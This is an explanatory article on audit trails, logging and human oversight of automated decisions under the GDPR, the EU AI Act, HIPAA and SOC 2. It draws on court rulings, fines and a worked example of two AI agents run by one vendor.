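# Audit trails and human oversight for automated decisions under the EU AI Act, SOC 2, HIPAA and the GDPR

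## What audit trails and human oversight are, and what kind of rule each regime is

An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did something, when, and on what authority. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an automated system, override it and stop it. Both are needed wherever software decides about people or handles their data, because an organisation will struggle to correct a decision it cannot reconstruct, and reconstructing it does little good if nobody had the power to change the outcome. The main regimes under which companies face demands for both include the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and SOC 2, an examination that accountants carry out on companies that provide services to other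 companies.

### The records behind a refusal

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000. According to HmbBfDI's interim report on the year's fines, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, without human involvement. When the customers asked for reasons, the company gave inadequate answers. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process, and the company accepted it. Thomas Fuchs, the commissioner, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in understandable terms.

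To give one of those customers an honest answer, an employee needs the applicant's data as the software received it that day, because a mistyped income may explain the refusal. The employee also needs to know which version of the software ran and what settings were in force, such as a minimum score of 560 for a card. They need the output, say a score of 540. They also need to know whether any colleague saw the case before the refusal went out, and whether that colleague had the authority to decide otherwise. If the customer complained, there should be a record of what happened next. With these records, the company can tell the customer that it had the wrong income on file, instead of only explaining how its scoring works in general.

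Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for giving that kind of general answer. *Privacy in the Banking Sector* (2023), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, describes a customer with a high income and a good credit rating who questioned a refusal and received only generic information about the scoring process. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner". The authorities in both cases punished poor answers, and neither case proves that records were missing. A bank needs good records to give a better answer, but it can hold a complete record and still send out a form letter.

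A log is a record that a system writes automatically when an event occurs. For the refused customer, it might be a single line with a time, an application number, a score and the word "declined". One definition in *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "a chronological record of system activities". An audit trail has to meet a higher standard. One definition in NIST's *audit trail* entry requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events". The term is used loosely, though, and the same entry also defines an audit trail as a record of who accessed a system and what they did there, which hardly differs from a log.

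The stricter sense is the useful one, because a company can have millions of log lines and still have no audit trail. The score may be in one database and the credit data in another that overwrites its records every night. The company may have kept no history of the settings file, and the reviewer's name may appear only in an email. Such a company lacks traceability, the ability to trace an outcome back to the inputs, software versions and people that produced it.

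Technical documentation, unlike a log, covers every applicant at once. It describes how a system works and why its maker believes it complies with the rules. The AI Act has separate requirements for documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties for permitted systems because of their listed use or their place in a regulated product. In AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law as first passed, Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Anyone explaining a refusal needs both, because the log records the 540 and the documentation explains what that number measures.

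### Where people come in

A person can examine a case before the decision takes effect. In the credit card example, a loan officer would read the file and the score before the refusal went out. Only this arrangement can stop an error before it affects the applicant. It is expensive, because somebody has to review every case, or at least every refusal. An officer with two hundred files a day may also simply confirm whatever the software suggests, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. If no person has a meaningful part in the decision, it counts as solely automated under the GDPR, even if an officer formally approves it.

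Review after the decision usually starts with a complaint, an appeal or a sample of closed cases. It costs less because most cases are never reviewed. But by then the applicant has already gone without the card, or the patient without the treatment. If someone doesn't complain or appeal, their case is reviewed only if it is in the sample.

A supervisor of the whole system, unlike an officer who reviews individual cases, watches refusal rates, error reports and odd patterns, and can switch the system off. The supervisor might notice that refusals doubled after a software update, which an officer reading one file at a time would probably miss. But switching the system off does not help people it has already refused, so supervision cannot replace review of individual cases.

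Article 14 of the AI Act contains elements of each. In AGORA's copy, the article bars deployers from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. It also requires that the people overseeing any high-risk system can override or reverse an output, watch for anomalies and bring the system to a safe halt.

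Each kind of oversight leaves different evidence. For review before a decision, the trail should show who reviewed the case, what information they had and what they decided. An entry that reads "approved by user 17", four seconds after the file was opened, suggests that the reviewer barely looked at it. For review afterwards, an outsider would want to see the original decision, the new one and the reason for any change. Supervision leaves alerts and a record of who responded to them.

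### Models, systems and agents

Much of the software that makes or prepares such decisions contains a model, a trained network that turns inputs into outputs but cannot carry out a decision by itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds further components, including an interface for processing inputs and outputs. EU law makes much the same distinction. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act quotes a recital under which models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

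The distinction between an AI system and an AI model is easier to state than to apply. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and they note that regulators often define a subtype, such as the general-purpose AI model, without defining the base term. The distinction can still determine who is at fault. In a Chinese case they describe, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had drawn out the behaviour.

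An AI agent is a model given instructions, tools and permissions so that it can carry out a task in several steps. One agent might have instructions to process treatment requests, access to patient records and permission to write results to a health plan's database. The same model with different instructions and access to an insurer's price tables is a different agent. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission notes that the term has no legal definition and that people use it for different things. But an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, so it counts as an AI system and the existing rules apply to it.

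Legal duties mostly depend on what a system is for and whose data it uses, so it matters which agent a record identifies. If two agents run on the same model, a log that names only the model doesn't show which one acted. This has led to interest in agent identity, which means giving each agent its own identifier and credential.

### What kind of rule each regime is

The GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without a national statute. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers personal data, whether or not AI is involved. It binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle data on their behalf. Each member state has its own supervisory authority to enforce it, as a University of Groningen textbook explains, and individuals can go to court if their rights are violated.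 Fines for breaching those rights can reach €20 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR*. The Hamburg and Berlin fines were far below that maximum.

The AI Act works more like product safety law. It binds mainly providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. Its requirements depend on how risky the use is. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. National market surveillance authorities do most of the checking, but the AI Office, a body within the Commission, checks some systems, chiefly those where one company or group built both a general-purpose model and the system on top of it.

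The AI Act's highest fines exceed the GDPR's. INNOQ's *Article 99*, an annotated edition of the penalty clause, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for breaches of other obligations. Article 86, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, gives people such as refused applicants a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on a high-risk system's output. But the core duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, moved the start date for systems with listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

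HIPAA is a US statute from 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has written detailed federal rules under it. It binds "covered entities", meaning health plans, clearing houses and most health-care providers, and their "business associates", the firms that handle health data for them. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and conducts compliance reviews, and according to HHS it refers possible crimes to the Department of Justice. Violations can bring civil penalties, criminal penalties if they are intentional, and separate action by state attorneys general, according to *HIPAA Enforcement and Penalties*, a practice note from the law firm Katten. HIPAA's privacy and security rules govern what happens to health data, so they don't cover whether a refusal of treatment was medically right.

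SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) is an examination required by customers' contracts rather than by statute. Certified public accountants examine a service company's controls, the procedures and technical measures meant to keep stated risks in check, against criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* lists the subjects as the security, availability and processing integrity of the systems that process customers' data, and the confidentiality and privacy of the information in them. A company that wants to sell to hospitals or banks may have little choice but to undergo the examination.

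If controls fail, the accountant notes the exceptions in the report and may qualify the opinion. SOC 2 itself imposes no fines, but customers may leave or enforce their contracts. A clean report does not protect an organization from a regulator, because the accountant tests controls against the profession's criteria, not the law that a supervisory authority applies.

### One vendor, two agents

A US vendor might run two agents on the same model. Agent A handles requests for prior approval, in which a US health plan decides in advance whether it will pay for a treatment. Agent B sets health-insurance prices for people who apply to an insurer in the EU. HIPAA applies to Agent A because the health plan is a covered entity and the vendor, which handles patients' data for it, is a business associate. The GDPR applies to Agent B because it processes applicants' personal data. The AI Act also applies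 to Agent B, because it covers providers outside the EU when people use a system's output inside the EU. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, counts the evaluation of insurance prices among high-risk uses, so Agent B falls under the Act's stricter rules. The vendor's SOC 2 report may cover both agents, depending on which services the vendor includes.

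## Automated decisions, human intervention and explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR limits what the EU insurer in the example may do with Agent B's prices. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The judgment settled a long disagreement among lawyers about whether a company could let software decide until a customer objected. The insurer therefore needs an exception in place before the software sets its first price.

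### How Article 22 works

The prohibition covers only fully automated decisions. If an employee genuinely considers the case, Article 22 no longer applies, though the rest of the GDPR does.

The decision must also have a serious effect on the person, either legal or "similarly significant". The Article 29 Working Party, the forum of EU data protection authorities until 2018, listed the loss of a housing benefit and the cancellation of a contract as legal effects in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). Similarly significant effects are harder to define. Under the guidelines, it matters whether a decision considerably changes someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

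Under the guidelines, a price can also qualify if it is so high that it effectively shuts someone out. A premium the applicant cannot pay probably meets that threshold, but a surcharge of €3 a month on a health policy probably does not. The insurer will rarely know in advance which applicants can pay, so it is safer to treat all of Agent B's prices as covered.

There are three exceptions. First, a company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person. The authorities read "necessary" strictly, so a company that could reach the same goal by a less intrusive method cannot use this exception. They suggest that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might qualify. Second, EU or national law may authorise the decision if that law contains its own safeguards. Third, the person may give explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful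 if the only alternative is to go without the loan or insurance policy.

Article 22(4) bars automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows the use of that data for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, the insurer must have suitable safeguards. An insurer that relies only on the contract exception therefore cannot let Agent B price applicants by their diagnoses.

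When a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. These rights matter mostly after the decision. An insurance customer who says that an illness ended ten years ago needs to reach an employee who can consider that and change the price. To prove that it honoured these rights, the insurer needs a record of the date of the request, what the customer said, who reviewed it, and the outcome with reasons.

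### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Many companies buy a score from another company and then make the final decision themselves. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

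The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

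This reading was meant to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain its refusal but usually could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The applicant could then get no explanation from either of them.

The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores plainly does. If it refuses 600, after its staff have looked at payslips and bank statements, the answer is much less clear. To argue the point, the lender needs a record of each applicant's score, the outcome and the other evidence its staff used. The agency also needs records of what its clients do with poor scores, and of the input data and software version used for every score it sends out.

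The consequences for Agent B's vendor depend on its role. If the vendor calculates prices on the insurer's instructions, the insurer remains the controller and is responsible under Article 22. If the vendor chose the data and method itself and sold the same risk score to twenty insurers, it would be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

### Uber and Ola: when human involvement is only symbolic

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by involving an employee in the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. One concerned drivers in the UK and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that a specialist risk team investigated and decided whether to close the accounts. A lower court had accepted this explanation.

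The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show human involvement that amounted to much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before cutting off their access, and it had given the court little information about what its employees knew or how qualified they were. The judges applied the test from the 2018 guidelines, under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

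The other two cases were about access to information. The court treated several routine functions as automated decisions with significant effects, including Uber's allocation of rides and Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay. Both companies relied on trade secrecy, but the court considered it disproportionate to leave drivers without an explanation for measures that took away work or income. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not fully complied in the case of two drivers.

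Courts in other countries need not follow these rulings by one national appeal court. But the court took its test from guidelines that authorities throughout the EU use, and the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller everywhere. To meet that burden, Uber needed evidence of what information the employee had, what they checked, whether they heard the driver's side, and why they agreed with the software. It also needed evidence about the employee's job, such as training records and a written rule allowing staff to overrule the system.

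Statistics on how often reviewers disagree with the software are useful here but easy to misread. If staff reviewed 5,000 flagged accounts and never reopened one, a judge may well suspect that they approved the software's decisions without really reviewing them, but a very accurate detector would produce the same figure. A company can tell the two apart by having a second team review a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendations.

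EU consumer credit law now avoids part of this dispute. Directive 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The right applies even if the assessment is not solely automated, so a bank cannot escape the duty by having a loan officer sign off.

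### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

A customer who asks why an automated decision went against them is entitled under Article 15(1)(h) to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The meaning of that phrase was uncertain for years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that the law required only a general description of the system, because the right to an explanation of an individual decision appears in the preamble, which is not binding.

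The Court of Justice took a different view in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had found CK's finances inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, to explain its logic, and an Austrian federal court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, declined because it thought the company had already said enough, so CK went back to court.

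The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. It reasoned from the safeguards in Article 22, since a person who cannot understand a decision cannot effectively contest it. A controller cannot meet this duty by providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because the customer would not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

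The refused credit card applicant scored 540, and the minimum was 560. The bank could explain that it had the applicant's monthly income on file as €2,100, and that an income of €2,600 would have raised the score to 565. An applicant who earns €2,600 would then know that the bank had the wrong income figure. To give this explanation six months later, the bank must have kept the input data and the settings, and it must still be able to run the version of the software that made the decision. Otherwise it has to calculate such alternatives when it makes the decision and store them.

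This becomes harder if a large language model sets the price. The same input can produce different outputs, and the model's justification for its price is also generated text, which may not match what drove the result. An insurer could run the model many times with small changes to the applicant's data to see how the price changes. It may be simpler to have the model gather the facts and use a fixed formula to set the price.

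Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company which believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. Companies have reason to worry about disclosure, because a fraudster who learns the exact threshold can stay just below it. They can still make that argument, but the authority or court now decides whether it succeeds. In practice, a company needs a full technical file for the authority as well as a short explanation for the customer.

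### Where the duty to keep records comes from

The GDPR has no general article on logging. Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, but this is an inventory that lists purposes, categories of data, recipients and, where possible, deletion periods. A company could complete it without logging any events. Companies still need logs because they can hardly meet other duties without them.

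| GDPR provision | Duty of the controller | Records it will need |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 5(2) and 24 | Be able to demonstrate compliance | The exception it relies on for each type of decision, software versions and settings, human reviews |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Explain the logic, significance and likely consequences of an automated decision | Input data, main factors, threshold and output for each person |
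| Article 32 | Keep data secure in proportion to the risk | Who viewed, changed or exported data, and when |
| Article 35 | Assess high-risk processing before it starts | A dated assessment of the risks and safeguards, including the planned human role, with later revisions |

The accountability principle in Article 5(2) strengthens the other duties by requiring controllers to show that they comply. In a case about hackers' 2019 theft of data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held (C-340/21) that a theft does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The Court also held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate, which would be hard for an agency without access logs.

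I v. Finland (2008), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, shows what can happen without adequate access logs. A nurse with HIV, who was a patient at the hospital where she worked, suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital's system displayed only the five most recent consultations, by department instead of by name, and deleted even those once the file returned to the archive, so nobody could establish who had looked. The court found that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life.

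Article 35 requires an impact assessment when a controller systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions with serious effects on the results. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if an employee makes the final decision. The 2018 guidelines advise controllers to record in that assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. A record made before launch is better evidence than one reconstructed after a complaint.

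The Law Enforcement Directive (2016), which covers police forces, prosecutors and similar authorities, is far more specific about logging than the GDPR. Article 25 requires logs of six operations: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must make it possible to establish the reason, date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it. Authorities may use the logs only for certain purposes, including checking lawfulness, security and criminal proceedings. In exceptional cases, member states could give old systems until May 2026 to comply.

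A private company could start from that list, but it would not be enough for Article 22 because none of the six operations is a decision. For example, a police force could log every consultation correctly and still be unable to explain why its software had flagged someone.

### Logs are personal data too

A log entry that links a score to an application number is personal data about the applicant, and if it names the loan officer, it is personal data about the officer too. The GDPR therefore applies to the log. The company may record only what it needs and keep it only as long as necessary, and it must protect the log like any other file. Article 25 requires systems to be designed with the same limits. As reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the article covers how much data the company collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores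 them and who can access them.

People can also ask to see log data about themselves. In Pankki S (C-579/21, 2023), a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data, and he wanted to know who, when and why. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes. He was entitled to the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the bank took the employees' rights into account.

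Deciding how long to keep a log is difficult because an organisation can keep it too long or delete it too soon. The GDPR's preamble rules out keeping personal data solely to answer possible future requests. But in Rijkeboer (C-553/07, 2009), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, the city of Rotterdam had deleted its records of who had received personal data after a year, while keeping the data itself for much longer. The Court of Justice held that this did not strike a fair balance unless the city could show that keeping the records longer would be an excessive burden.

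France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep access logs for six months to a year, or longer if they can justify it. That is reasonable for spotting an intruder but too short for defending a decision to refuse a loan. Under German law, for example, a claim normally expires three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of it. A bank might therefore delete routine access logs after a year but keep a small decision file, with the inputs, software version, output and any review, until the period for claims has run out. The file does not need the whole chat with the customer or a copy of every document. The GDPR exempts data that a company needs for legal claims from the right to erasure.

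This problem is more pressing with agents. A full trace of Agent B's work might include the applicant's medical letters, every intermediate text the model produced and every database query. Keeping it all for years would make it easier to reconstruct the agent's work, but would also create a second, badly organised store of health data.

### Recent fines and guidance

Recent enforcement has mostly concerned what happens after an automated decision. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a company over refused credit cards because it had failed in its duties to inform and to answer access requests. Berlin's authority had earlier fined another company on similar grounds, and also found a breach of the Article 22 safeguards. Both companies would now face the more precise standard set in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

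Italy's authority has looked more closely at how a system operates. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €5 million over its handling of the data of more than 35,000 riders. Foodinho's software assigned orders to riders and gave them scores that affected their access to shifts. The authority found that the company had not given riders the required means to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence and the platform sent an automatic message deactivating his account.

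In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. It warns that a human reviewer can create a false sense of security if they lack the time, information or authority to intervene, and it discourages organisations from using reviewers to take the blame for a poorly designed system. The paper is not binding, but it gives authorities a reason to ask for more evidence of oversight than an organisation chart. Experiments on reviewers, covered in a later section, support its warning.

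### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording. The European Commission proposed a new version on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, but the proposal has not become law. On the same day, the Commission separately proposed the AI Act amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the two are easily confused. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act amendment on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

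The Commission proposed rewording the rule to say that a decision with serious effects may rest solely on automated processing if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would replace a prohibition with a conditional permission. The more practical change is that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have taken the same decision. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then use the contract exception much more easily than it can today, but it would still have to offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

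Governments were wary of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the Council's first compromise appeared to have dropped the new structure of Article 22. By April, according to the Council of the EU, the compromise kept a prohibition with limited exemptions and repeated the Commission's point about contracts only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides judges but does not create rules. A lobbying submission to the German government, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the Council's version barely differed from the current article and did not make automated decisions fit for the future. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further compromise from 21 May, again starts from the person's right not to be subject to such a decision and keeps the three safeguards.

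The Council was due to settle its position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had reached agreement on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the outcome on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, which suggests that automated decisions were no longer among the main disputes.

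Parliament has not yet settled its own position. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled in Parliament to the data protection and electronic privacy parts of the package. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says EU leaders had called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, a deadline this package will miss.

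The same package could also make explanations harder to get, because the Commission proposed letting companies refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. The drivers who took Uber to court wanted the information partly for a dispute about work, so a company might have used such a rule against them. In May, the Council of the EU narrowed the proposal to cases where the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. The Council's examples also include requests intended to harm a court case, and employers may try to read that example broadly. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki (2026) on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

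## What the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has an article on logging, Article 12, which covers every high-risk system. But it specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. Providers of other high-risk systems, including Agent B's vendor, have to work out for themselves which events to record.

### How a system becomes high-risk

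Some AI systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Under Article 6(1), the system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party assessment before sale (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text). Software that sets the dose in a medical device could meet this test. Since July 2026, the Act has stated that software used only for convenience or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

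Other systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, or assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Agent B's use is therefore on the list, but pricing car insurance is not.

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. An agent that sorted insurance applications by language might qualify. The provider must document why it considers the system exempt before launch, register the system and show that documentation to an authority on request.

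The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health or finances. Agent B profiles applicants by estimating their future medical costs from their data, so it is always high-risk. If an employee approved every price, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply to the insurer, but the AI Act's high-risk rules would still apply to Agent B.

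### What Article 12 requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. This is a design requirement, and the duty to keep the logs comes from other articles. "Lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to log. Agent B must still be able to record events in its fifth year, but nobody has to keep its first-year logs until then.

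The logs must serve three purposes, which determine what counts as a relevant event. The last column of the table gives examples for Agent B, none of which come from the Act.

| Purpose in Article 12(2) | What it means | Events Agent B might record |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks and substantial modifications | Noticing that the system may threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or that an unplanned change has affected its compliance or changed its intended purpose | A new model version, edited instructions, an applicant older than anyone in the test data |
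| Post-market monitoring | Letting the provider follow how the system performs after sale | Errors, average prices by age and sex, prices corrected after a complaint |
| Monitoring by the deployer | Letting the insurer supervise the system in daily use | Each price with its time and software version, and any change by an employee |

Article 12 does not expressly require a system like Agent B to log the time of an event, the input, the output, the software version or a reviewer's name. It also has no rule on protecting logs from later alteration. A vendor has to derive all of this from the three purposes.

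None of those purposes includes explaining a decision to the person it affects. A vendor could log only errors, software updates and weekly average prices, and argue with some justification that this is enough to monitor the system. The insurer could not then use the logs to explain an individual customer's premium, although the GDPR requires it to give that explanation. An insurer that buys Agent B should therefore ask for a contract that requires the vendor to log individual prices.

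The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The logs of these systems must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result, a check covered in the next section

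If police used such a system at a railway station, the log would show that it ran from 8:00 to 16:00 on 3 March, that it compared faces with a list of missing people, which image produced a match, and which two officers checked it. The Act requires the log to include only input that led to a match, so it need not show how many people the system scanned or which missing people it failed to recognise. The log must also identify the officers who checked a match, but it need not record whether they thought the match was right.

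### How a log reaches the authorities

Suppose an update causes Agent B to charge women more than men for the same health cover because of their sex, which EU law forbids. The insurer is the deployer, and its staff are probably the first who could notice.

Deployers need logs they can read. Article 13(3) requires the vendor to supply instructions for use that describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the log has a field called "adj_7", for example, the instructions should explain that it holds the surcharge for medical history.

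Article 26(5) requires the insurer to monitor Agent B on the basis of those instructions. If the insurer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so charging women unlawful prices would count even if nobody's health was harmed.

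Financial institutions, which include insurers according to the Act's preamble, can fulfil this "monitoring obligation" by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. It is unclear whether this exception also covers the reporting duties in the same paragraph, so a cautious insurer would report anyway.

Article 72 separately requires the vendor to monitor Agent B's performance throughout the system's lifetime by collecting and analysing data, including data from deployers. If twenty insurers use the agent, the vendor may detect a difference between men's and women's prices that is too small to stand out in one insurer's data. To do so, it needs the insurers' logs in a form it can compare.

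Article 73 requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it occurred. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The same pricing fault in several countries might count as a widespread infringement. The vendor must also investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

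These deadlines give the vendor a practical reason to log more than the minimum. If it has recorded which software version produced each price, it can compare prices before and after the update in an afternoon. Otherwise, it may spend most of the 15 days working out which customers the new version handled.

The authority can then make a reasoned request for the logs, and Article 21 requires the provider to give access to them. A US vendor also needs an authorised representative in the EU who can provide that access. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the vendor or the insurer.

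Under the July 2026 amendment, a vendor that the AI Office supervises because its group also built the underlying model reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep any data the office needs to assess compliance, which could stop the routine deletion of logs during an investigation.

All of these access and retention duties for logs apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If Agent B runs on the vendor's servers, the insurer may hold no logs. If the vendor rents its model from a third company, that company may hold the only record of the model's inputs and outputs. Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. Since the amendment, a breach of that duty can lead to a fine. Article 25(4)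 does not mention the supplier's logs, so the vendor should settle access to them in that agreement.

### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. EU or national law can override this minimum, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. But the GDPR sets no fixed retention periods, so a company that wanted to delete its logs after three months would need a more specific rule.

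This minimum is separate from the ten years for which Article 18 requires providers to keep their documents, though companies sometimes confuse the two. These documents include the technical documentation, the description of the quality management system, any decisions by outside assessors, and the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system complies with the Act. The ten years start when the provider puts the system on the market or into service. If the vendor launches Agent B on 1 March 2028, it must keep these documents until March 2038, but a log entry from 1 June 2028 could be due for deletion in December 2028.

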